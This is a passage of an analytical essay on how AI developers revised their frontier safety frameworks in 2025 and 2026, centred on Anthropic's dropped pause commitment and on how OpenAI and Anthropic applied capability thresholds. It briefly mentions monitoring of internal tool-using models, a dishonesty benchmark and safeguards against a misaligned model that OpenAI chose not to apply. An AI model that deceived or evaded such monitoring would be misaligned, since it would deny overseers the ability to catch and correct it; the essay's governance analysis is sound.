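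Companies can also change a document without issuing a new version. In March 2025 Meta changed the text of its first framework but kept the same version number. The original covered models that would match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. Meta deleted "match or", which narrowed the whole framework to models that would exceed them. Zhu found nine such changes across all companies, most of them trivial corrections, and noticed them only by comparing archived copies.

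### Adaptation or weakening

Some of the passages that changed had seemed to support one reading or the other when taken alone. Google DeepMind's reference to an "appropriate governance function", for instance, could have been a drafter's habit. But Stelling and colleagues point out that version 2.0 of the framework had named three councils. The company therefore knew the names when it removed them in version 3.0.

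The same revision made several other commitments looser:

- Google DeepMind had said it "will" update its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) through further attacks by testers and new threat models. It now says it "may" do so if monitoring after release makes this necessary.
- A list of what that monitoring would draw on, such as attempted misuse and continued testing, became the bare phrase "post-market monitoring".
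- Two separate cyberattack thresholds, with quantitative benchmarks, became one shared definition.
- The company may now take into account how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

Google DeepMind changed its threshold for automated AI research in two ways. It removed "2x" as an example of how much faster AI progress would have to become, and it replaced "can or has been used" to accelerate progress with "has been used". It said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Removing "can" may matter more than removing the number, though the number has attracted more attention, because a model that could speed up research no longer meets the definition until someone has used it to do so. A doubling of progress is difficult to measure. Anthropic says the same about its own threshold but kept the number.

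xAI went the same way between February and August 2025. It had committed to external tests of its safeguards, and replaced this with a statement that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. It had said it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and changed this to "may notify". Neither change depends on any scientific question, and xAI has published no account of any of its four revisions.

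Even so, a change that looks like a weakening can be an improvement. In June 2026 xAI dropped its numerical limit on MASK, the dishonesty benchmark. It now says it applies acceptance criteria to each risk it identifies, with a margin of security. Zhu codes this as a weakening because a general standard replaced a number. But a company might remove such a number either because it realised the number measured the wrong thing or because it feared failing the test.

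Stelling and colleagues write that without change logs and stated reasons for the changes, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from a weakening of commitments. A company might tighten its internal procedures while simplifying the public text. They consider the ambiguity most serious when a change comes shortly before an important release. They credit Anthropic with explaining at length why it removed its pause commitment.

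When companies do give reasons for a change, they seldom say that a danger has proved smaller. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its change log cites "regulatory obligations", and the European code does require an assessment at least every twelve months, so Microsoft has adopted the legal minimum as its own standard. Naver dropped its promise to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, saying that separate criteria for context, use and impact were better than a single measure of performance. They may well be better, but Naver could have kept the three-month schedule as well.

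Zhu did not classify the companies' reasons for the 230 weakenings, so it is unknown how many cite evidence of lower risk. None of the examples that Zhu quotes in full cites such evidence. For cyberattacks, the evidence has pointed to higher risk. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

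Some process commitments have also disappeared, although uncertainty makes them more useful. OpenAI described its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) as a "living document", so it had always reserved the right to revise it. But the framework also provided for staff to work specifically on finding new categories of risk, because OpenAI thought its list was almost certainly incomplete. A developer that honestly doubts its list has good reason to keep looking for more risks, but by late 2025, Stelling and colleagues found no company that scored above 10% on a commitment to look for unknown ones.

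### The Future of Life Institute's verdict

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Reviewers objected that Anthropic would now only consider a pause, depending on its competitors, and that OpenAI can adjust its requirements if rivals do less. They judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had also backslid.

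Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index, using 37 indicators in six areas and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five companies also answered a survey. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and not every reviewer graded every area. The institute averaged the results but kept individual grades confidential. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D.

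The institute is not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could lose credit on that indicator for disagreeing with the institute about policy, even if it keeps its promises.

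The claim about pauses doesn't depend much on that outlook, because anyone can compare the texts. But Meta's case is less simple than the verdict suggests. Its old framework said it would not release a model with a "high" risk rating. The new one permits release if safeguards bring the risk down to a moderate level, a change Meta lists in its log. But Meta also requires strong additional evidence that those safeguards can withstand attack. Zhu therefore records both a weakening and a strengthening, and counts more strengthenings than weakenings in the revision as a whole. The institute's reviewers also credit Meta with better threat modeling, and the company rose from sixth place to fourth.

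The index also doesn't independently confirm what Stelling and colleagues found, because the institute's section on frameworks used indicators and underlying evidence from SaferAI, where that team did its work. All the studies also rely on the same company documents. Since their findings agree, it is unlikely that anyone misread the documents, but we learn little more about why the companies changed them.

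The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. These statements bear on motive, since companies caught in a collective-action problem would make them. But they commit the companies to little while no such agreement is in sight, and the companies haven't defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

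### Details promised for later

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish frameworks, including thresholds for intolerable risk, by the next summit, a deadline that outsiders could check. That summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver and Magic had published their frameworks by summer 2024. According to the publication dates Zhu collected, six more companies met the deadline between 3 and 11 February: Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (with a draft) and Cohere. NVIDIA followed on 17 February. The other eight signatories had still not published a framework by the end of 2025.

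The deadline clearly led companies to publish something, since six documents are unlikely to have appeared within nine days by coincidence. It did much less to improve the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues score all twelve companies below 25% on stating how much risk they will accept in terms an outsider could verify. Anyone could check whether a document existed on 11 February, but they had no clear way to tell whether the word "severe" counted as a threshold.

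xAI's draft promised a revised policy within three months, by about 10 May 2025. The company published it on 20 August, more than three months late and after the release of its Grok 4 model in July. A young company might miss such a date for innocent reasons, so the delay alone has a likelihood ratio close to one. What arrived is more informative. Zhu counts 17 weakenings, 10 strengthenings and 7 additions in the August text, which is the one that lost the commitment to external testing. The extra time did not produce a generally firmer policy.

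Another of xAI's promises became less detailed. In December 2025 the company still planned to supplement its MASK limit with thresholds on other benchmarks, but six months later it removed the limit itself. A company that was honestly uncertain could have abandoned benchmarks after finding that they didn't work, but it would have been able to explain why.

OpenAI's Critical level is a more important test, because the company had expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, but a model reached it first. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that when OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, much of the framework dated back to 2023, and the company's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical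 level for cyberattacks, and it still linked to the April 2025 framework as the one it was applying.

Searches have not found the rewritten framework, even after OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a long statement on safeguards, on 18 November, so it is too early to say whether the text will be stronger or weaker. The statement describes stricter practices than before. Frontier models train without live internet access, every model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and then to release, and OpenAI monitors all internal uses in which a model can operate tools. The new monitoring is a substantive change, since it adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to The Next Web.

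OpenAI could still describe all this in the new framework as current practice without promising to continue it. In the November statement, OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether the protections are sufficient, whereas the 2025 framework made that group responsible for reviewing the relevant reports. The statement is a blog post rather than a policy, and the wording may be casual. If OpenAI repeats it in the new framework, it will weaken the commitment at the point where someone inside the company could object to a release.

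### Change logs as a remedy

A general statement can satisfy both California's requirement to justify a revision and the European code's requirement to log how and why the framework changed. Zhu found that companies did not fully identify 60% of changes before California's law took effect and 67% after, but the sample of three revisions before and five after is too small to attribute the increase to the law. Zhu also found no account of xAI's June 2026 revision, and does not say whether this broke the law, which does not define "material modification".

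Zhu proposes that companies list every material change to a commitment and its direction. A longer explanation would not be enough, since Anthropic published over 14,000 words with version 3.0 and still did not fully identify two thirds of the changes. Accounts with more separate items tended to be more complete, but the pattern is weak because it rests on only eight revisions.

The simplest complete record is a redline, a copy of the text with every deletion and insertion marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. For the small revision that followed, the redline showed all five material changes, while the company's two written summaries left out one and didn't say in which direction another went. However, a company can bury an important change in a redline among hundreds of punctuation changes. Readers also need the old versions.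 Anthropic keeps a change log for its separate compliance framework but has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the log against them.

A list of changes would still not show whether a company was honest about weakening a commitment. Each entry would also need a reason and, for a relaxed safeguard, evidence that the risk is lower or the safeguard unnecessary. A company that relaxed a rule because of its rivals could say so, as OpenAI did with its competitor clause. Giving reasons would take little extra work, since whoever approved a change presumably had one. Omissions would then be much stronger evidence of intent than they are now, because a company that had gone through its framework line by line could hardly blame carelessness.

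## Anthropic's pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's pause commitment is the best-documented case of a safety promise that changed as it became harder to keep. The successive versions of the policy are public, the official who led the final rewrite has described working under the old one, and employees have argued publicly with critics about what the company had promised.

### The promise and its exception

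The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). More capable models would need the stricter safeguards of ASL-3, then ASL-4, and so on. The policy's central sentence, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them faster than it could meet the safety procedures for their level.

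The "and/or" left some doubt about which failures would stop training and which would only delay a release. Anthropic had settled this by the time of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Training would stop only if the weights were not secure enough, and could continue even if the safeguards against misuse were unfinished.

While this part of the promise became more exact, the competitor clause became broader. Williams and Freund compare the wordings in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI would help to stop it. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer, not only a bad actor, was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards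 and so put the world at serious risk. The reasoning was that Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small.

| Version | Default if safeguards are not ready | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | Pause | Another developer passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards |
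| 3.0 (February 2026) | No general duty to pause | Delay a highly capable model if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards |

The idea included some exception of this kind from the start. METR's September 2023 introduction to such policies suggested that a developer might continue if its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks. But the developer would first have to exhaust other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first exception was narrower than METR's, but its second was looser because the company could lower its safeguards before making its case to the government.

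Anthropic's change log for version 2.0 describes eleven of the "most notable changes" but omits the wider exception. The exception was in a footnote, and whoever compiled the log may have thought it minor. But that footnote determined whether the pause commitment would bind the company when it was hardest to keep.

### The missing fourth level

Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it had models that needed ASL-3. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, relied on this promise when he answered critics that year, pointing to a "commitment to develop conditions that will halt scaling after ASL-3".

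Anthropic withdrew the promise in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1*, which took effect on 31 March 2025, before activating its ASL-3 safeguards in May. It disclosed the withdrawal in the policy's change log, saying that keeping the promise would add needless complexity because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

The same update provided part of the promised detail by setting out two higher thresholds. A model would cross one if it let a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons program. It would cross the other if it helped compress two years of AI progress into one, which Anthropic put at roughly a thousandfold increase in effective computing power within a year, compared with a usual 35-fold. But Anthropic left it to "a future update" to describe the ASL-4 safeguards that the weapons threshold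 would probably require. Version 2.2, released six weeks later, repeated the same sentence.

Anthropic did at least limit this deferral by promising to describe the safeguards for each threshold before it trained or deployed any model that reached it. Putting off the descriptions would therefore have delayed the company's own models. A drafter who was honestly uncertain could well have written such a clause.

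The update never came. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic stopped defining future levels, explaining that a specific list of controls for them was "overly rigid". This is reasonable for misuse or deceptive models, where nobody knows which controls will work, but less convincing for security. Anthropic already knew in 2025 that ASL-4 meant protecting model weights from state-level attackers, and RAND had published a security scale with a level for that. In version 3.0, Anthropic used this scale to recommend roughly level 4 to the whole industry, but stopped promising to meet that standard itself.

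The undefined threshold for cyberattacks also disappeared. Williams and Freund report that version 3.0 no longer mentions cyber operations and does not explain why. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think such attacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If so, Anthropic had learned something that would have justified the change, and it could have explained this in a sentence.

### Three reasons for version 3.0

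In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic began to separate its own plans from its recommendations to the industry. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did less, and now starts with weaker ones, which it will raise if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

Even the conditional delays in the table are narrower than they seem. They apply only to "highly capable" models, and for now Anthropic tests for these only by how much a model speeds up AI research. A model that could help a team design a new biological weapon would not trigger a delay for that reason alone. The duty to delay also applies only when the evidence is "clear" or "strong", so doubt about competitors favors going ahead.

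In its announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (2026), the company gives three reasons.

One problem is a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those tests don't show that the risk is high either, and slower studies finish only after more powerful models have come out.

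The political climate is another factor. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but it now finds that they put competitiveness and growth first.

The company also argues that the stricter safeguards may be impossible without collective action. It quotes RAND's judgement that level 5 security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible".

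Only the ambiguity of the thresholds is a claim of scientific uncertainty, and it explains less than it first appears to. Under the old policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it already had to act as though the model had crossed it. By the company's own account, this worked for ASL-3 without excessive burden. But the ambiguity kept Anthropic from persuading anyone else. Anthropic writes that its internal doubt "translates into a weak external case" for action across the industry, which is a political argument, although it starts from a gap in the science.

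The claim about impossible safeguards is almost the opposite of a claim of ignorance, because the company has to know roughly what the safeguards are to say that it cannot provide them. RAND's quoted judgement concerns level 5, while Anthropic recommends level 4 at its highest thresholds. The judgement was also not new. RAND published its report on securing weights in 2024, and Anthropic cited the report in version 2.2, where the company also described its own required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". That description may have been true of ASL-3, but nobody could have known whether it was true of ASL-4, which the company had not defined.

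Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that doing so would have betrayed the spirit of the policy. I think this counts in its favor. A loose definition would have been easier for a company that only wanted to look committed, since few readers would have noticed and newspapers would have had no broken promise to report.

### What replaced the pause

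Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals such as building an automated system that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program, or keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behavior. These goals are "not hard commitments", but the company promises to grade itself on them in public and says it will try not to lower them simply because it failed to reach them.

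Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They give its view of how dangerous its models are, including some it uses only internally, and whether the benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic thinks the absolute risk is high and goes ahead partly because rivals pose the same danger, it must also explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The reports and roadmaps make Anthropic's thinking easier to see, but nothing in them stops a model. Chris Painter of METR liked their transparency but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly without any single moment setting off an alarm.

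Later revisions have not restored the pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2 April 2026) changed the test for a highly capable model. The February version used a fixed benchmark, the average pace of AI progress between 2018 and 2024. The April version uses double the pace expected if AI were not contributing to research, and adds a second route for models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers. The new benchmark is harder to check because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without AI's help. But it fits the danger better, because progress could double for reasons unrelated to automation, such as more spending on chips. The version in force since July still makes the delay depend on a "significant lead".

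### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. He defends it at length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), speaking only for himself.

His central idea is a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer make a good case that its models are low-risk but can't yet convince most people that the risk is high. In 2023 he had imagined roughly a single line, which companies would cross early enough to prevent harm but late enough for people to believe a warning. He now expects Anthropic to spend a long time in the grey zone. A company that paused there would appear to be raising a false alarm, and its rivals would probably find it easier to recruit and raise money.

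He also argues that a rigid commitment helps only if its author predicted the future well. If not, staff may follow the letter of a pointless rule, neglect better work, and come to resent safety rules in general. He gives the example of security, where ASL-3 led Anthropic to put great effort into protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave its systems. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention from many duller improvements. Staff also disagreed about the goal, and some thought ASL-3 required protection even against skilled employees with authorized access to the weights, a group that version 2.2 put out of scope.

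In Karnofsky's experience, strict rules can work when the target is ambitious but achievable. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to certain kinds of misuse without the policy, because doing so required many teams with other priorities to cooperate. But when Anthropic was preparing for ASL-4, its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready except by pausing, potentially for years. The goals felt "daunting and abstract", and the company seemed to have to choose between trying long shots and making gradual improvements while hoping the requirements would not apply soon.

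If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of those thresholds, the policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but says he felt the pressure himself.

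An example with invented numbers shows the effect of such pressure. Suppose evaluators under no pressure declare a model "below the threshold" in 90% of cases where that is true and 10% of cases where it is false. The declaration is then nine times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. If pressure raises those figures to 99% and 50%, it is only about twice as likely. The evaluators are still right about nearly all the safe models, but their declaration is much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

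This is a better argument for loosening the rule than the general complaint that the science is young. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, and both worked for the company that would lose money from a pause. Anthropic could instead have kept the duty to pause and given that decision to somebody with less to lose. Karnofsky says that suitable outside reviewers are hard to find, partly because so many of Anthropic's employees have social ties to the people who might do the job, or could become their donors. That is a real obstacle to making the change quickly, but it doesn't fully answer the case for making it.

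His testimony supports part of the uncertainty reading, because the grey zone is a gap in knowledge that remained despite a serious effort to close it. But he also makes clear that better measurement would not have kept the pause commitment in place. He thinks pausing alone would have been a bad idea for Anthropic even if a model had crossed the higher thresholds, and he doesn't believe such a policy would make any leading company do so to a significant extent. On that view, the obstacle was what Anthropic would have had to give up to keep the promise, as the strategic reading predicts.

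His two statements about pressure also deserve different weight. An official gains little by admitting that his company had a strong motive to misjudge its own models, so the admission is probably true. His assurance that the company made no unreasonable calls is weaker evidence, because he would give it whether or not the pressure had affected those calls. Haisley and Weber's dictators seem to have believed their convenient estimates, and a team that had talked itself into a favorable result would sincerely deny it.

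Karnofsky also disagrees with Anthropic about the cause of the change. In version 3.0, Anthropic attributes it to a "collective action problem". Karnofsky writes that he doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, because some competitors would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. He adds that the poor prospects for regulation were already known, and that the rewrite was mainly meant to correct design flaws. He considers both accounts honest, and they may be, since people in large organizations often support the same decision for different reasons, but an outsider can't take either account as the reason for the change.

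Karnofsky began to push for the new approach in February 2025. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, says that many staff could read early discussion of something like it in January. Versions 2.1 and 2.2, which kept the pause commitment and promised more detail about ASL-4, came out that March and May. The new approach was still a proposal then, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the changes only shortly before the announcement. Still, readers in the spring of 2025 would have wanted to know that Karnofsky, the person working full-time on the policy, thought its central promise was a mistake.

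### The dispute over broken promises

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Critics complain that its employees spoke as if the company wouldn't use that right to avoid a pause.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, writes in the comments on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them. Some said that Anthropic was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and would pause if it could not. He says he replied that Anthropic could not achieve this and would change the ASL-4 security requirement before it had to meet it, and that they told him he lacked the expertise to judge.

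In the 2023 exchange he cites most, someone had complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the sentence about pausing, and called the complaint lazy. After version 3.0 came out, he defended that answer. He said he had understood the question to be whether the text stated the conditions, which it did, and that whether Anthropic might later change the text was a separate matter. He added that he had always expected such policies to work by turning into regulation, which now seemed extremely unlikely to him.

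Habryka replied with a comparison to a website that assures a worried user that its privacy policy forbids passing private messages to third parties. A week later, the owner changes the policy under a clause that allows it, sends the messages to strangers, and explains that the assurance only described the policy at the time. Habryka thought the word "actually" showed that the questioner wanted to know what Anthropic would do.

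Hubinger is right about the literal content of the old text, and I think Habryka is right about what a normal reader would have taken from the conversation. Thomas takes a similar position. He considers Hubinger's comment a poor example but accepts the wider criticism, and says he was one of the employees who presented the promises as more "ironclad" than they were. He also says that no version made clear what a "commitment" was, and that the early ones had "huge decision-critical ambiguities you could drive a truck through".

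The commitment was clear about when Anthropic would pause but vague about how hard it would be to change that rule. Anthropic could have settled the second point in 2023 without any experiments, for example by requiring a year's notice before weakening a pause condition or ruling out changes once a model was close to a threshold. The ambiguity was also useful to Anthropic. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, argues that the company and its staff used the impression of a firmer commitment to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and promote voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict rules. Thomas grants that the policy played some part in recruitment but doubts that it weakened regulation, since the aim was to show that such rules worked so that lawmakers would adopt them.

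None of this proves that anyone meant to mislead. Habryka says that Karnofsky had been consistent with him over the years, and Karnofsky was describing a much weaker promise than the one Habryka heard from others. Several people at the company seem to have held different beliefs about the same document, and the word "commitment" was broad enough to fit all of those beliefs.

The promise had some value even though Anthropic could revise it. Changing the policy took Karnofsky about a year of effort, and he objects to the idea that the company could do so at any time. That much friction is useful, though it is much less than people expect of a binding commitment.

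Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force Anthropic to pause at some point, and he and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. Mowshowitz reports that the price has fallen to about 0%. The price is weak evidence about anyone's honesty in 2023, because traders now know that Anthropic has removed the commitment. The market's existence is stronger evidence, because a person who privately thought the promise was for show would have had little reason to help create a public record that could embarrass him.

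The critics do not want Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks a company should face consequences when it breaks its word. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the promise in practice. He advises reading the new commitments as statements of intent. He doubts that public goals will push the company as hard as the threat of a pause did, and says he will admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a real sacrifice.

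### A mixed verdict from outside

Williams and Freund first viewed version 3.0 negatively but became more favorable as they studied it. They had never thought a pause likely. In their view, Anthropic could keep the commitment and fall behind, keep it and then invoke the exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last option. Relying on the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't.

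They also stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The ASL-3 protections remain, and the company added a promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost. This is consistent with Zhu's count of 56 existing commitments that Anthropic weakened, removed or moved in the same revision, because the company mostly gave up future obligations. One that might soon have applied was the duty to write a full safety argument for any model able to do the work of an entry-level researcher. Version 3.0 no longer has that threshold.

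However, they think removing the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They expect a report that admits high risk to cause less alarm than a pause would. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding enough in return.

Two of Williams and Freund's criticisms help to distinguish honest uncertainty from strategic vagueness. The first is that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its safety goals, or required board approval for releases above a certain level of capability. These commitments would have been fairly easy to make and required no new science. The second is that if the real obstacle is that rivals won't stop, Anthropic should be campaigning hard for rules that bind everybody. In March 2026, Williams and Freund judged that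 its efforts seemed to fall short of what its own reasoning implied, though they allowed for the difficult politics.

### Scoring the case

The table sets the case against the six predictions made earlier.

| Prediction about | What happened | Reading it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Location of precision | Exact about the pause itself, vague about how firmly the promise bound the company | Mixed |
| Direction and disclosure of revisions | The exception widened and the pause went as higher thresholds came near; Anthropic explained the removal openly but left the wider exception out of its change log | Strategic on direction, mixed on disclosure |
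| Arrival of promised detail | Two thresholds arrived, the ASL-4 safeguards never did, and the cyber clause vanished without explanation | Strategic |
| Conduct under doubt | Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards when it could not rule out the danger | Uncertainty |
| Private against public precision | Staff discussed a replacement while the public text still promised more detail | Strategic, weakly |
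| Effort to learn | Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk | Uncertainty |

The evidence in the row on private precision is weak, partly because the known private documents have innocent explanations. Anthropic kept a confidential list of the specific weapons-related abilities that would worry it, and planned to share it with government institutes. Publishing it could help an attacker. Karnofsky has a private note on when a unilateral pause would be right, but it is his own work and he has very little confidence that he could turn it into a rule.

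Multiplying the rows together would be a mistake, because the end of the pause commitment, the missing ASL-4 safeguards and the early internal drafts all follow largely from one judgement, that Anthropic should not stop alone. They are closer to one observation than to three. I think the company was honestly unsure what its models could do and fairly sure that it did not want to pause, and that not wanting to pause explains the change in the text better than the uncertainty does.

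The collective-action explanation fits part of this. A company that would stop if its rivals did might well write the conditional delays in version 3.0. But those delays require little of Anthropic while rivals show no sign of meeting the conditions, and Karnofsky calls them an attempt to signal intentions.

It is unclear how far any of this applies to other developers. Anthropic's employees argue with critics on public forums, but no comparable account from inside Google DeepMind or xAI has appeared, so the same pressure may exist at those companies, or it may be weaker because they promised less. Karnofsky is also only one witness, and he led the change he defends.

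Anthropic's promise was also unusually exact, so the case is better evidence of what happens to precise commitments than of why companies write vague ones. It may still affect how companies word future commitments. Anthropic drew years of criticism for a commitment that G42 and OpenAI made in similar form and that most companies never made. Someone drafting another company's policy could respond by writing "may" instead of "will" to avoid the same treatment. Karnofsky wants readers to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a promise is bad. But his own account of the ASL-3 work depends on the embarrassment of missing a public goal, and companies will feel less of it if nobody objects when they loosen one.

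## What companies did when an unclear clause had to be applied

A company eventually has to decide whether a real model has crossed one of its thresholds, often on mixed evidence. We would expect a company that was vague out of honest uncertainty to choose caution, even to its own disadvantage, and one that was vague for strategic reasons to go ahead.

How much an expensive precaution reveals about a company's motives depends on the outside pressure at the time. Suppose the precaution costs a company C, looking careful to regulators and customers is worth R, and the company values the added safety itself at S. A company that cares only about appearances takes the precaution when R > C. A company that means what its framework says takes it when R + S > C. Taking the precaution distinguishes the two only if C lies between R and R + S.

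In an invented example, a delay costs a company $10 million, and the added safety is worth $8 million to a sincere company and nothing to an insincere one. If looking careful is worth $4 million to each, only the sincere company delays, because its total benefit of $12 million exceeds the cost. If a scandal raises the value of looking careful to $15 million, both companies delay, and an outsider can't tell from the delay which one is sincere.

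The table lists eight decisions from 2025 and 2026. The entries on outside pressure are rough judgements.

| Date and model | Clause | What was unclear | Decision | Cost to the company | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | ASL-3 safeguards for models that could help build weapons | Whether the model was far enough below the threshold | Applied the safeguards | Filters and security work, no known delay | Low |
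| July 2025, ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | "High" level in biology | Whether it could help a novice create a biological threat | Treated it as High | New monitoring | Low |
| February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | "High" level in cybersecurity | Whether test scores meant real attacking ability | Treated it as High | Held back some access | Moderate, as SB 53 had just taken effect |
| February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex | Safeguards against a misaligned model | Whether they applied to a model with limited autonomy | Did not apply them | None | Complaint after release |
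| June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | "Critical" level in cybersecurity | Whether the tests captured real attacks | Rated it High | Limited preview | Moderate, with the US government involved |
| 2026, Anthropic's models | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Whether a model could stand in for scarce experts | Judged it uncrossed | None known | Unclear |
| August 2026, Astra (OpenAI) | Duty to halt development at Critical | Whether the model was Critical, and what a halt meant | Paused work that failed new security requirements | Delayed research | High |
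| September 2026, Astra | Safeguards required for release | Whether they were strong enough | Released it with limits on cyber use | Delays and interrupted customer tasks | High |

Only two companies made these decisions, and most of the evidence comes from their own reports. Cautious decisions are also easier to see, because a company that takes a precaution tends to announce it, while one that resolves a doubt in its own favor may report only that the model did not reach the threshold.

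### Precautions near the threshold

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 safeguards. It applied them anyway, as its policy required in cases of doubt. The decision is therefore better evidence that Anthropic kept its commitment than that it exceeded it. But the company could have declared the model safely below the threshold, and outsiders would have had little basis to dispute this.

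Anthropic could take the precaution of releasing Opus 4 with the protections in place partly because it had prepared early. It explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it began work on the safeguards while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still didn't need them. In the same month as the release, it also made the standard somewhat easier to meet by ruling skilled insiders out of scope.

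Anthropic called its decision to treat the model as though it had reached ASL-3 "precautionary and provisional". A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about how this differed from a model that had actually reached ASL-3. The safeguards are the same in both cases, but because the decision is provisional, Anthropic can remove them if later tests are reassuring.

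Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks online, as High in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. It was the company's first release at that level, and OpenAI built a two-stage monitor for it. The company reused the design for cybersecurity in 2026. Each later precaution of this kind takes less work than the first, so it is weaker evidence of sincerity.

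The best-documented precaution is the cybersecurity rating of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a model has to pass three kinds of test before the company will consider rating it High:

- In capture-the-flag challenges, the model breaks into software to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
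- In CVE-Bench, it finds and exploits real flaws in web applications. It succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 87% for its predecessor.
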